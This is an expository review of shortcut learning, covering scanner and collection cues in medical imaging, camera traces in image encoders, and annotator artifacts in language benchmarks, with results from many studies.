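The matching was also less thorough, since the Adelaide data recorded fewer variables. Even so, Gale's model probably does detect fractures. It could in principle have reached 0.99 by using unrecorded variables, but those would have to predict fractures almost perfectly, and in New York the image, the patient data and the hospital data together reached only 0.91. Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model* describes a later audit of a hip fracture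 model, also trained on Adelaide X-rays. That model did exceptionally well on images from an outside hospital but made troublesome errors on patients with unusual anatomy, which suggests that it was using the bones in the image.

### When the sick and the well come from different collections

At Mount Sinai the scanner was only correlated with the diagnosis. But early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained on data in which the source of an X-ray completely determined its diagnosis, because they took their positive and negative X-rays from separate collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, with 408 positive images from websites and figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Networks trained on it did well on new images from the same two collections but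 lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Simpler networks lost as much performance. To check whether the Spanish cases were just harder to see, the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, and the original networks still lost as much.

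The researchers also tested one cue directly by swapping the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. Giving the negative image the other collection's marker multiplied its predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, while the positive image's odds fell by a factor of nearly 300. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds far less. The test used only one pair of images, but it shows that the network used the marker, which a heatmap could only have suggested.

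Although the Valencia positives and negatives came from one region, networks trained on them also did much worse on the other dataset. The positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from one. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later tested four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had put together, but not in the three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was BIMCV, which had supplied DeGrave's Spanish positives. A collection can therefore pass such a test and still reveal the diagnosis once somebody combines its positives with negatives from elsewhere.

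Mammography researchers are also tempted to add cases from public collections of confirmed cancers, because cancers are rare in screening and these collections are easy to add. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started with data from a Canadian screening programme in which 1.3% of 5,997 cases were suspicious. A classifier trained on this data reached an AUC of 0.737. The AUC fell to 0.644 when they added abnormal cases from a Chinese collection, to 0.640 when they added cases from a collection of scanned American films, and to 0.620 when they added both. At a fixed threshold, the share of suspicious images that the classifier caught fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%.

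The researchers had treated all the images identically. They cropped each one to the breast, blanked out the background with its labels and markers, and rescaled the brightness. A classifier could still tell the three collections apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the added cases drew the model towards recognising the source. (Toufah and colleagues found that in some mammography collections a model can predict the label from the dimensions of the image file, without any pixels.)

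One of their results fits that explanation poorly. They tested the mixed models on sets that included outside cancers but only Canadian normal images. A model that had learned to treat every foreign-looking image as suspicious would have easily picked out those cancers, yet the AUC stayed at about 0.65. Perhaps the outside cases hurt performance simply because the public collections mostly contain obvious cancers, whereas screening turns up subtle ones.

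### Can a model recognise the scanner without using it?

The difference between what a network's features contain and what its diagnosis depends on matters most for foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images for others to reuse. Users often keep the model "frozen" and train only a small classifier on top. The frozen model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation. If the representation contained no information about the scanner, no classifier built on it could use the scanner as a cue.

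Evidence from 2026 shows that current models encode which hospital or scanner an image came from. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, tested three frozen models, two trained on pathology images and one on ordinary photographs, on microscope slides of lymph nodes from four hospitals. Simple classifiers identified the hospital almost perfectly from the representations of all three. In the researchers' main data, 460 liver scans from three MRI machines, classifiers could also identify the machine from every representation tested, with AUCs from 0.857 to 0.998.

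*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that one can read the site of a brain scan from a foundation model's features before the model has had any pretraining. Medical pretraining may therefore not be the source of this information. "Site" in that paper includes the people each centre recruited as well as its scanner and settings, so some of what looks like an effect of the scanner could be a real difference between patients.

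Information about the scanner or hospital in a model's representations does not necessarily harm a diagnosis. In the liver study, the representations that revealed the machine most clearly did not do consistently worse on a new machine. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, argues that being able to read the scanner from a representation does not demonstrate a shortcut. It calls for stronger evidence, from changing the cue itself, breaking its link with the label, or comparing the same tissue under different scanners. DeGrave's marker swap changes the cue, and both Badgeley's matching and Zech's artificial hospital rates break the link. Most of the evidence on foundation models so far concerns only what their representations contain.

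The liver study includes one clear case of harm, though in an older kind of model that used measurements of shape and texture. Cirrhosis, or severe scarring, was present in 38% of the patients on one machine, 61% on the second and 52% on the third. A software error had emptied the liver region in 115 of the 460 examinations, and its effects differed from machine to machine. The model still had a respectable AUC of 0.726 for cirrhosis on the third machine when its training data included other patients from that machine. When the researchers left that machine out of training, the AUC fell to 0.171, which means that the model usually scored patients without cirrhosis as more likely to have it than patients who did. The researchers found the software error only because they investigated this result, since their usual test mixed all three machines together and didn't reveal the problem.

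### Belief cues in images

Most of the cues so far are batch cues. The NIH's choice of metal token, for example, didn't depend on what anyone thought was wrong with the patient. Other marks are on the image because a doctor had already formed a view about the diagnosis.

Pen marks on skin can give away a doctor's opinion, since doctors draw them around or beside a mole they intend to remove. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites an experiment in which a network rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when the skin next to them was marked, which led to more false alarms. Some of the paper's own images also showed marked skin, but its researchers thought this was probably less of a problem because every lesion in the images needed removal. When doctors believe the same thing about every lesion in a dataset, a mark that reflects that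 belief gives a network little help in telling the lesions apart.

Chest tubes can give away a diagnosis in a similar way. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. In an emergency department, it could then clear the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they haven't been treated yet and have no tube. The arrows that DeGrave's networks picked up on in published COVID-19 images may be another example. Researchers draw arrows to point at what they have found, although the networks could equally have used them as a sign of where an image came from.

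A belief can also shape a dataset without leaving any sign of it in the network's input. Na and Ahn (2026), in *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs*, studied a public set of knee X-rays from 186 patients, 128 of whom had a fracture of the tibial plateau, the top surface of the shinbone. Doctors order a CT scan when they suspect this fracture, and the dataset included a CT scan for 126 of those 128 patients but for only 24 of the other 58. A network given the X-rays reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 0.833. A simple model given no pixels reached 0.814 using facts such as the patient's age, the image size and whether there was a CT scan.

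Because the scores were similar, the test cannot establish what the network learned. The network never received the CT variable, so it had not necessarily learned the doctors' suspicion. Na and Ahn then tested whether the models could identify which of six fracture types a patient had, using only the 128 patients with the fracture, nearly all of whom had a CT scan. The model without pixels fell to 0.177, close to the 0.167 expected from guessing, while the network reached 0.345. The network had therefore learned something from the X-rays, though not much.

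At the other extreme, networks can make predictions about things on which no clinician could have had a view. *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024) describes networks trained to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) quotes a passage giving AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could also learn the year in which an X-ray was taken. With belief cues ruled out for the beer and bean predictions, the networks may have used a batch cue, such as the equipment, or something about the patients, since a knee X-ray may well show a person's sex or weight, and both are associated with drinking habits.

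| Case | Likely cue | Kind | What the evidence settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, several hospitals (Zech and colleagues) | Look of each hospital's images | Batch | Networks used it when it predicted the label |
| Pneumonia, ward or emergency department (Zech and colleagues) | Make of machine | Possibly both | Recognisable; use untested |
| Hip fracture (Badgeley and colleagues) | Scanner, order priority and others | Both | The model needed some of them, but which ones is unclear |
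| COVID-19 (DeGrave and colleagues) | Markers, image edges, arrows | Mostly batch | The swap shows use of the marker |
| Mammography (Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues) | Look of each collection | Batch | Recognisable; use doubtful |
| Liver scarring (Pritha and colleagues) | Look of each machine's images | Batch | Mixed testing hid a serious error |
| Melanoma | Pen marks | Belief | Marks raised the network's scores |
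| Collapsed lung | Chest tube | Belief | A warning, without a test here |
| Knee fracture (Na and Ahn) | Existence of a CT scan | Belief | In the dataset, but not in the network's input |
| Beer and beans (Hill and colleagues) | Equipment or patient traits | Not belief | Which of the two is open |

Pen marks, chest tubes and some of the cues in the COVID-19 images may, like the portable machine, keep working as cues at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues point out that even the half of the performance that remained in Spain may not reflect disease, because differences in patient positioning appeared in both datasets.

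The hip fracture study is the hardest case to sort. Order priority is a belief cue almost by definition. The scanner may be both a batch cue and a belief cue, because staff send patients to different departments according to what they suspect, and the departments have different scanners. When Badgeley and colleagues matched patients on symptoms as well as age and sex, the odds of a fracture became equal on the two most common scanners, even before they matched on the scanner itself. This is what one would expect if the choice of scanner had depended on the staff's first impression of the patient. They then matched on the scanner, the priority and everything else at once, so we cannot tell how much of the model's 0.78 came from the equipment and how much from that first impression.

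## What do a photographer's choices tell a model?

Photographers, like hospital staff choosing an X-ray machine, usually see the subject before they decide how to record it. At a football match they fit a long lens because the players are far away. For a portrait they often open the aperture (the hole that lets light through the lens) to blur the background. Digital cameras store these settings with the picture as Exif data. *Cascade Luminance and Chrominance for Image Retouching* (2022) compared the settings of 5,000 photographs with their content and concluded that the two were related. Boutell and Luo (2004) had already used this link by giving a classifier the exposure time, the distance to the subject and whether the flash fired, as extra clues for telling indoor scenes from outdoor ones and for finding sunsets.

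Most image models receive only pixels so, as with X-rays, a photographer's choice matters only if it affects them in a way that helps predict the label.

### Telling datasets apart

Early evidence that collectors leave traces in their data came from comparing whole datasets. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of 12 popular image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Some collections specialised in city streets and others in single objects, so the researchers repeated the test using only cars, cropped from the pictures in five collections. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. One collection had more side views, for example, and another had many racing cars. The average precision of models trained to find cars also fell from 53.4% on their own collection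 to 27.5% on others.

Torralba and Efros suggested that one cause was "capture bias", photographers' tendency to take pictures of an object in similar ways. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) uses the term for the effects of both the device and the collector's preferences about viewpoint and lighting, so the term covers batch cues as well as belief cues. Torralba and Efros also noted that photographers' habits might be the same in every collection. This kind of test would miss such shared habits. For example, if everybody photographs football with a long lens, the lens is a cue for football in every collection but doesn't help to tell the collections apart.

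In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with three huge collections of web images: YFCC (photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site), CC and DataComp. A modern network identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, where guessing would get 33.3%. Twenty researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

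Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise and changed the colours, and the networks' accuracy stayed above 75%. They took this as evidence that the networks were using more than technical traces, such as file compression, to tell the three collections apart. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree. The collections' pictures differ in original size, so resizing them all for a network leaves slightly different marks. To test this, they made 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Three networks trained on the real pictures each assigned between 746 and 831 of the textures to DataComp.

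Two of Saleknia and Sabokrou's other results are harder to interpret. When they shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it again, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%. But shrinking removes real detail as well as resizing marks, and Liu and He's networks, trained on 100 times as many pictures, still scored 78.4% on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained networks only on the difference between each picture and a resized copy, and these scored 88% to 89%. That difference is largest along edges, though, so it probably preserves the outlines of objects.

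To measure content alone, they sorted the pictures into three groups by visual similarity, without using the dataset labels. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of pictures. This probably underestimates the differences in content, because the most obvious visual groupings may not be the ones that separate the collections. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, replaced each picture with a caption written by another model. A classifier given only the captions still identified the collection for 63.8% of short captions and 66.1% of long ones. Captions contain no pixels, so most of that accuracy must come from content.

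The networks therefore seem to use both content and resizing marks, but neither reveals much about individual photographers. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and DataComp many digital graphics because their builders used different websites and filters. For a model trained on a mixture of the collections, content and resizing marks are mainly cues to which collection an image came from.

### Can a model tell which camera took a picture?

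In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of the camera itself in 47 image encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into representations. Some had learned from pictures labelled with the object they show. Others, such as OpenAI's CLIP, had learned to match pictures with their captions. A third group, called self-supervised, had learned from pictures alone, typically by giving altered copies of the same picture similar representations.

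Ramos and colleagues built a dataset called FlickrExif by downloading 356,459 Flickr photographs with their Exif data, taking no more than ten a month from any one person. They trained simple classifiers to predict the camera's manufacturer and settings from each encoder's representation, and tested them on photographs by people who were not in the training data.

An encoder that recognises a bird could help a classifier guess that the lens was long, even if the lens left no trace in the pixels. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 95% of each picture, leaving only a thin border visible. They had already tested encoders on other pictures and found that they could no longer recognise objects with that much hidden.

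The classifiers still predicted both the manufacturer and the settings better than chance. With nine manufacturers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. Every classifier that used a CLIP-type encoder was more than 20% accurate, and some were more than 30% accurate. No classifier that used a self-supervised encoder passed 30%, although some self-supervised encoders gave the best results for other attributes.

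Accuracy rose when the researchers covered less of the picture. They suggest that the classifiers were then also using the link between a photo's subject and the camera settings. That is plausible, but covering less of the picture also exposes more of any trace the camera leaves, so the rise in accuracy does not measure the strength of that link.

A second collection, PairCams, tested whether these traces interfere with recognising the subject. It has 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Exposure was automatic and the flash was off, so the photographer had few choices to make.

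Ramos and colleagues gave each encoder one photograph of a pair and had it find the other among many distractors. All the encoders did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the query, and the CLIP-type encoders got worse by the most. One that was almost perfect with the easier distractors fell below 85%. It sometimes ranked a photograph of a different subject from a similar camera above one of the same subject from a different camera.

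Self-supervised training may give more protection because it usually heavily alters the colours and sharpness of the pictures, which disturbs the camera's traces. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model with similar alterations, its representations contained less information about how the pictures had been processed and, less consistently, about the camera. The alterations can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another model trained on captions, was trained without them and still retained relatively little information about compression.

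### Strengthening and weakening the link

Ramos and colleagues could not establish why encoders retain this information. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps encoders predict a picture's subject during training. They took about 40 million captioned web pictures that still had Exif data from a version of the LAION collection, and used software to sort the captions into 6,238 topics. Camera settings varied with the topic. Pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths (a long lens magnifies distant things) than pictures of plots of land. Aperture differed between wedding and eyewear pictures, and exposure time differed between bird and kitchen pictures.

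They measured the strength of such links with Cramér's V. To calculate it, count the pictures for every combination of topic and settings, then work out what each count would be if topic and settings were unrelated. For each combination, square the difference between the two counts and divide by the expected count. The sum of the results is called χ². Then

V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) ),

where n is the number of pictures and k is the number of topics or of settings combinations, whichever is smaller. V is 0 if topic and settings are unrelated and 1 if one completely determines the other. In the worked example of the hospital with two X-ray machines, V between machine and disease is 0.66.

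Stojnić and colleagues then made three training sets of 6.4 million pictures each. A settings combination here means a manufacturer, an aperture, an exposure time and an ISO speed (the sensor's sensitivity to light).

| Link | How they chose the pictures | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Only the 40 most common topics for each settings combination | 0.396 |
| Natural | At random | 0.255 |
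| Weaker | Topics cut to equal size within each settings combination | 0.166 |

They trained the same network on each set, using CLIP's training method, and tested it on PairCams. The stronger link consistently made the network more easily distracted by camera type, while the weaker link tended to make it less so. Object recognition was also best with the weaker link and worst with the stronger one. Two other network designs gave similar results. It was less clear how the link affected a classifier's ability to read the settings from the representations.

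This is good evidence that the link causes the sensitivity, because the researchers changed the link deliberately. Choosing different pictures can change other things too, although the mix of topics stayed broadly similar across the three sets.

A second experiment avoided that problem by keeping the same pictures and changing only their compression. The researchers used ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of object, and randomly assigned each class one of 22 compression settings. They varied the share of pictures that followed the assignment, from none to all. As the share rose, the trained networks got better at recognising objects in test pictures that followed the same assignment. They got worse on ordinary test pictures, though not noticeably while the share was low. They also got better at identifying the camera's manufacturer and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated.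 Learning to use one technical trace seems to have made the networks more sensitive to others.

The effects are much smaller at natural strength. A standard network trained on the unaltered ImageNet lost 3.5 percentage points on PairCams when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the query. Its accuracy at recognising objects differed by 2.7 points between the most and least helpful arrangement of compression settings. (Stojnić and colleagues also tested ways to reduce this sensitivity during and after training.)

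### A classifier that learned the phone

A model can also rely entirely on camera cues instead of learning the intended task. Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020), in *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, wanted to tell which of two manufacturers had made a shampoo bottle, using differences in the batch code printed on the underside that even trained experts find hard to see. After running into camera bias, they collected 3,090 new pictures in the same room and under the same lighting. Four people photographed both manufacturers' bottles equally often with five makes of phone. The researchers could then create a link between phone and manufacturer by leaving out some combinations.

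| Training pictures | Accuracy on a balanced test set |
|---|---|
| Both manufacturers, all five phones | 97.4% |
| Both manufacturers, iPhone and Samsung only | 95.7% |
| Manufacturer 1 on iPhone and Samsung, manufacturer 2 on Huawei and Redmi | 50.5% |

These figures are for one of five network designs, and the others showed the same pattern. The bottom two rows use about the same number of pictures, so too little data does not explain the drop in accuracy. The network in the last row assigned every iPhone and Samsung picture to manufacturer 1 and nearly all the Huawei and Redmi pictures to manufacturer 2. On the fifth phone, which was absent from its training data, it was right 54% of the time. The network in the middle row did well on all three phones absent from its training data. Pictures from only two phones were enough, as long as the phone did not predict the manufacturer.

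Jackson and colleagues also investigated how the networks recognised the phones. Randomly changing the colours made little difference to the better networks, which ruled out the phones' colour settings as the explanation. A network trained on the left halves of the pictures could identify the phone from the right halves, so it was probably not relying on the sensor's noise pattern, which differs across the image. The networks most likely detected the sharpening, compression and other processing that each phone applies automatically.

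### Is it the photographer's belief?

In the shampoo experiment, the phone is purely a batch cue, because nobody chose it based on who they thought had made the bottle. The lens at a football match is closer to a belief cue, but a spectator in the stands needs a long lens to fill the frame whatever they think about the game, much as a patient on life support needs a portable X-ray. People who photograph sport professionally may also own different cameras from people who photograph land for sale. In automatic mode, the camera sets the exposure from the available light, so a long exposure shows that the kitchen was dark, which is a fact about the scene rather than anyone's opinion.

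Websites leave further traces when they resize, sharpen and compress uploaded pictures, and these may be the easiest to detect. The CLIP-type encoders in the study by Ramos and colleagues could reveal compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy, far higher than for the camera's manufacturer. However, the pictures in that test were not covered up.

The LAION experiment does not separate these explanations. Its combinations of settings include the manufacturer, which is equipment, as well as aperture and exposure, which the photographer may or may not have chosen. They leave out focal length, so the researchers observed the link between football and long lenses but did not directly manipulate it. PairCams, the test of sensitivity, compares types of camera. The experiment therefore shows that links between subject and camera data affect what a network learns, but not how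 much of the effect comes from the photographer's judgement. To find that out, researchers would have to keep the camera and processing fixed and vary only the link between lens choice and subject.

### When does a lens cue do harm?

Photographers nearly always know what they are photographing, so their choices are reliable evidence of the subject. A model that uses the lens as a clue may sort a photo library more accurately, as Boutell and Luo intended. Stojnić and colleagues report that networks more sensitive to technical traces are also better at spotting AI-generated pictures.

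Camera settings can mislead a model when nobody chose them to suit the subject. Suppose a blurry green picture is twice as likely to show a plot of land as a football pitch, judging by its content, and long lenses are ten times as common in pictures of football as in pictures of land. A model that combines the two correctly will favour football by five to one. That is right for ordinary photographs but wrong for those taken by a surveyor who uses one long lens for everything, for which the odds should still be two to one for land. Security cameras and cameras on cars have the same problem because their lenses are fixed before anything comes into view.

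Framing is also the photographer's choice. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected test pictures with random backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints. Object-recognition models of the time scored 40% to 45% lower on these pictures than on other benchmarks. Some of that drop may only be because objects are harder to recognise from odd angles, but it suggests how much the models had benefited from photographers putting things where people expect to see them.

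## What do annotators' habits put into the labels?

For many language datasets, paid workers write the examples themselves, whereas a photographer records something that already exists. The workers are told the label before they start, so the text they write can contain many cues to what they believe the label is, even if nobody has made a mistake.

### Writing sentences to order

Researchers have studied how annotators' habits affect labels most closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The hypothesis is an entailment if the premise makes it definitely true, a contradiction if the premise makes it definitely false, and neutral if it might be either. SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, uses captions of Flickr photographs as premises. Online workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption,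 one per label. Its successor, MultiNLI, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) counted which words appeared with which label and found that the workers had developed habits.

| Label | What workers tended to do | Telling words in SNLI |
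|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Make the premise vaguer or shorter | animal, outdoors, at least |
| Neutral | Add a motive or a detail | tall, favourite, because |
| Contradiction | Deny something, or swap the activity or animal | nobody, sleeping, cat |

"Cat" is probably on the list because so many photographs showed dogs. Some habits may have come from the instructions, whose example began with two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment mentioned animals outdoors, and the sample neutral sentence described the dogs running to catch a stick.

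Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. (A model given only part of the input, which should not be enough to determine the label, is called a partial-input baseline.) The classifier labeled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI correctly. Without the premise, it should have done no better than always giving the most common label, which is right for 34.3% of SNLI and 35.4% of MultiNLI.

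Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same hypothesis-only test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets whose hypotheses people had written for the dataset. The network did no better than guessing the most common label on three of the five datasets where people had only judged existing pairs.

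Workers' habits don't always explain a high score without the premise. The network also reached 86.6%, against 65.4%, on a software-generated dataset with hypotheses about whether experts or a campaign were sentient. General knowledge is enough to answer many of those.

Models that received the premise as well as the hypothesis also seem to have used the cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their classifier had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. This difference somewhat exaggerates the models' dependence on the cues, because the wording of a hard pair often points to the wrong label and the pair may be harder in other ways too. A score of 72.7% on such pairs also means that the model was relying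 heavily on the premise.

### Recognising the writer

A few people can write a large part of a dataset, so a model may learn their habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), using MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. One of OpenBookQA's 84 workers wrote 24% of its examples. The researchers added its writer's identifier to every example and retrained the language model BERT.

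| Dataset | Accuracy without the identifier | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). In MultiNLI, every worker wrote all three kinds of hypothesis, so a worker's identifier alone can hardly predict the label. The identifier presumably helps the model interpret that worker's words, since "some" may be a sign of entailment when one worker writes it but unrelated to the label when another does.

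Models could often identify which annotator wrote an example without being given an annotator ID. A model trained to do this achieved F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA workers, but below 0.5 for MultiNLI's top workers.

Geva and colleagues also tested models on examples written by workers who had contributed nothing to the training data. For groups of five occasional OpenBookQA workers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. For the other two datasets, accuracy was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than on the random test set.

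To test whether new workers had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of the held-out questions by each of the most productive workers into the training set. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points in both multiple-choice datasets, which difficulty alone should not cause. Some of that rise may reflect subject matter instead of style, if workers wrote several questions on related topics. In MultiNLI, which has far more examples and is less dominated by a few people, accuracy changed only marginally.

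### Do current language models still use these cues?

All these models had trained on the dataset that tested them. People now usually give a large language model the task without any such training, so it has had less opportunity to learn one dataset's habits. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of these models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok 4.7 and the older GPT-4o, by deleting words that a human reader would need. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

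share kept = (score after deletion − chance) / (score before − chance).

With all the nouns removed, the seven models that answer directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI. They kept 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI.

MultiNLI has been on the web for years, so the models might have memorised it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore built 368 new pairs, most with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in MultiNLI's style or under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels.

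| What the models received | MultiNLI style | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences (accuracy) | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| No nouns (share kept) | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs (share kept) | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Every model did better on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the other pairs when the nouns were missing. When only the nouns and verbs were kept, which also removes "not", "no" and "never", all seven models tested this way did worse on the MultiNLI-style pairs. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the pairs were new.

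The top row shows that the models can do the task without the cues. The deletions show that the models can exploit the cues when little else is left, but not how much they rely on the cues in complete sentences. A "not" that appears in only one of two sentences is evidence of contradiction, so some of the advantage may come from what the sentences mean. The hypotheses without cues were also longer, which could affect the comparison.

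Having language models write the sentences does not remove the habits. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI's human-written sentences. They scored 64% and 72% on SNLI itself, but 82% and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4. GPT-4's writing seems to show much the same habits as the workers' writing, in a stronger form.

Newer kinds of benchmark have similar problems. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) cites a classifier that scored 83% on TruthfulQA-v2, a test of truthfulness, using only the answer options. Some of that score may reflect knowledge, since a model can recognise a false statement without seeing the question. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) cites work on the FEVER fact-checking dataset in which models given only the claim were competitive with models also given the evidence.

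### When the label is a judgement

The workers in these studies wrote texts to fit labels they already knew. Radiologists instead choose a label for an existing X-ray, so any grading habit directly affects the label. For example, they grade knee arthritis from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, and *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* notes that different readers often disagree.

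Lenskjold, Brejnebøl and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence tools trained on human-labeled data reflect human biases*, tested a commercial tool that grades knee arthritis and is approved in the United States and Europe. They mirrored each image, so that a left knee looked like a right one. Mirroring does not alter the arthritis, but the tool gave the two versions different grades in 20% to 22% of cases in a test set of 50 patients and in 13.6% of cases in a cohort of 8,273.

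Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that the tool learned this unevenness from the people who labelled its training data. That is plausible, but the mirror test can't rule out other causes, such as a training set with more severe disease on one side, or a network that never learned to treat mirror images alike. The tool was not significantly less accurate than senior radiologists. As Lenskjold and colleagues point out, unevenness can even raise a tool's measured performance, presumably because its readings match the radiologists' more often when it has the same habits.

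A network can be trained on patients' judgements instead of radiologists'. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes one that learned to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients reported.

Researchers can take labels from court registries instead of hiring annotators, because courts file each decision under headings such as the type of court or the form of the document. But the heading often appears in the document itself. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) used a keyword search that looks for a label's name in the first 1,500 characters. It distinguished Dutch court judgments from the Procurator General's advisory opinions with 96% accuracy, against 50% for always giving the more common answer. When identifying the type of French court, it scored 84%, against 33% for the same baseline.

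To find out whether language models depended on the printed names, Ovcharov masked them in the six tasks where the search had done better than always guessing the most common answer. Eight of nine models lost a significant amount of accuracy in at least four of the six. Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on the Dutch task. Claude Sonnet 5 never lost more than 4.2 points, but that doesn't show that it reasoned about the law. According to Ovcharov, models that still did well on the Dutch task used the name of the Procurator General's office, which the mask had left in place.

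The models did more than find the printed word when identifying the form of Polish decisions. With the words visible, they scored barely higher than the search, which got 66%. Masking the words cut the search's score to 33%, while the models still scored 57% to 71%.

Reading the heading is a sensible way to sort court documents, and a lawyer would do it too. It is a shortcut only if someone treats the model's score as a measure of legal understanding. The French labels are closer to a collector's habit. The registry files 112 decisions of the Cour de cassation, one of France's highest courts, under "other", although they are in substance ordinary judgments of that court. No model labeled more than 2.4% of the "other" documents correctly, and a model could do better only by learning the registry's filing practices.

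### How reliable must a cue be?

Words such as "nobody" are strong but rare cues, and researchers did not control how well they predicted the label. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) controlled this by adding an artificial cue to multiple-choice questions. They put "(Reward: 5)" next to the right option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others, as if a reviewer had already scored them. They then trained three language models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on thousands of these questions, always with the correct answer as the target.

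When the high score moved to a wrong option, the models chose that option for 97% to 100% of questions from CommonsenseQA. Models trained on the same questions without annotations did so for 12% to 16% in the main comparison. Training with the word "Florp" worked as well as training with "Reward". When the test questions had no annotations, the models trained with annotations still answered 72% to 78% correctly on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed that they depended on the annotations.

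Jia and Wu then varied the annotation's reliability, *p*, the probability that it marked the right option in training. On ARC, a set of science questions, a model followed a misleading annotation 5.3% of the time after training with *p* = 0.5 and 94.6% of the time with *p* = 1. When they tested more closely spaced values of *p* on school mathematics questions, this rate rose steeply, with the midpoint of the rise at a *p* of about 0.88 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen3 and 0.94 for Gemma.

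A rough calculation shows why the threshold might be there. Suppose a model's own working gives the right option with probability *q*. If the model and the annotation disagree, and their errors are independent and evenly spread over the wrong options, the odds that the annotation is right and the model wrong are

*p*(1 − *q*) to *q*(1 − *p*).

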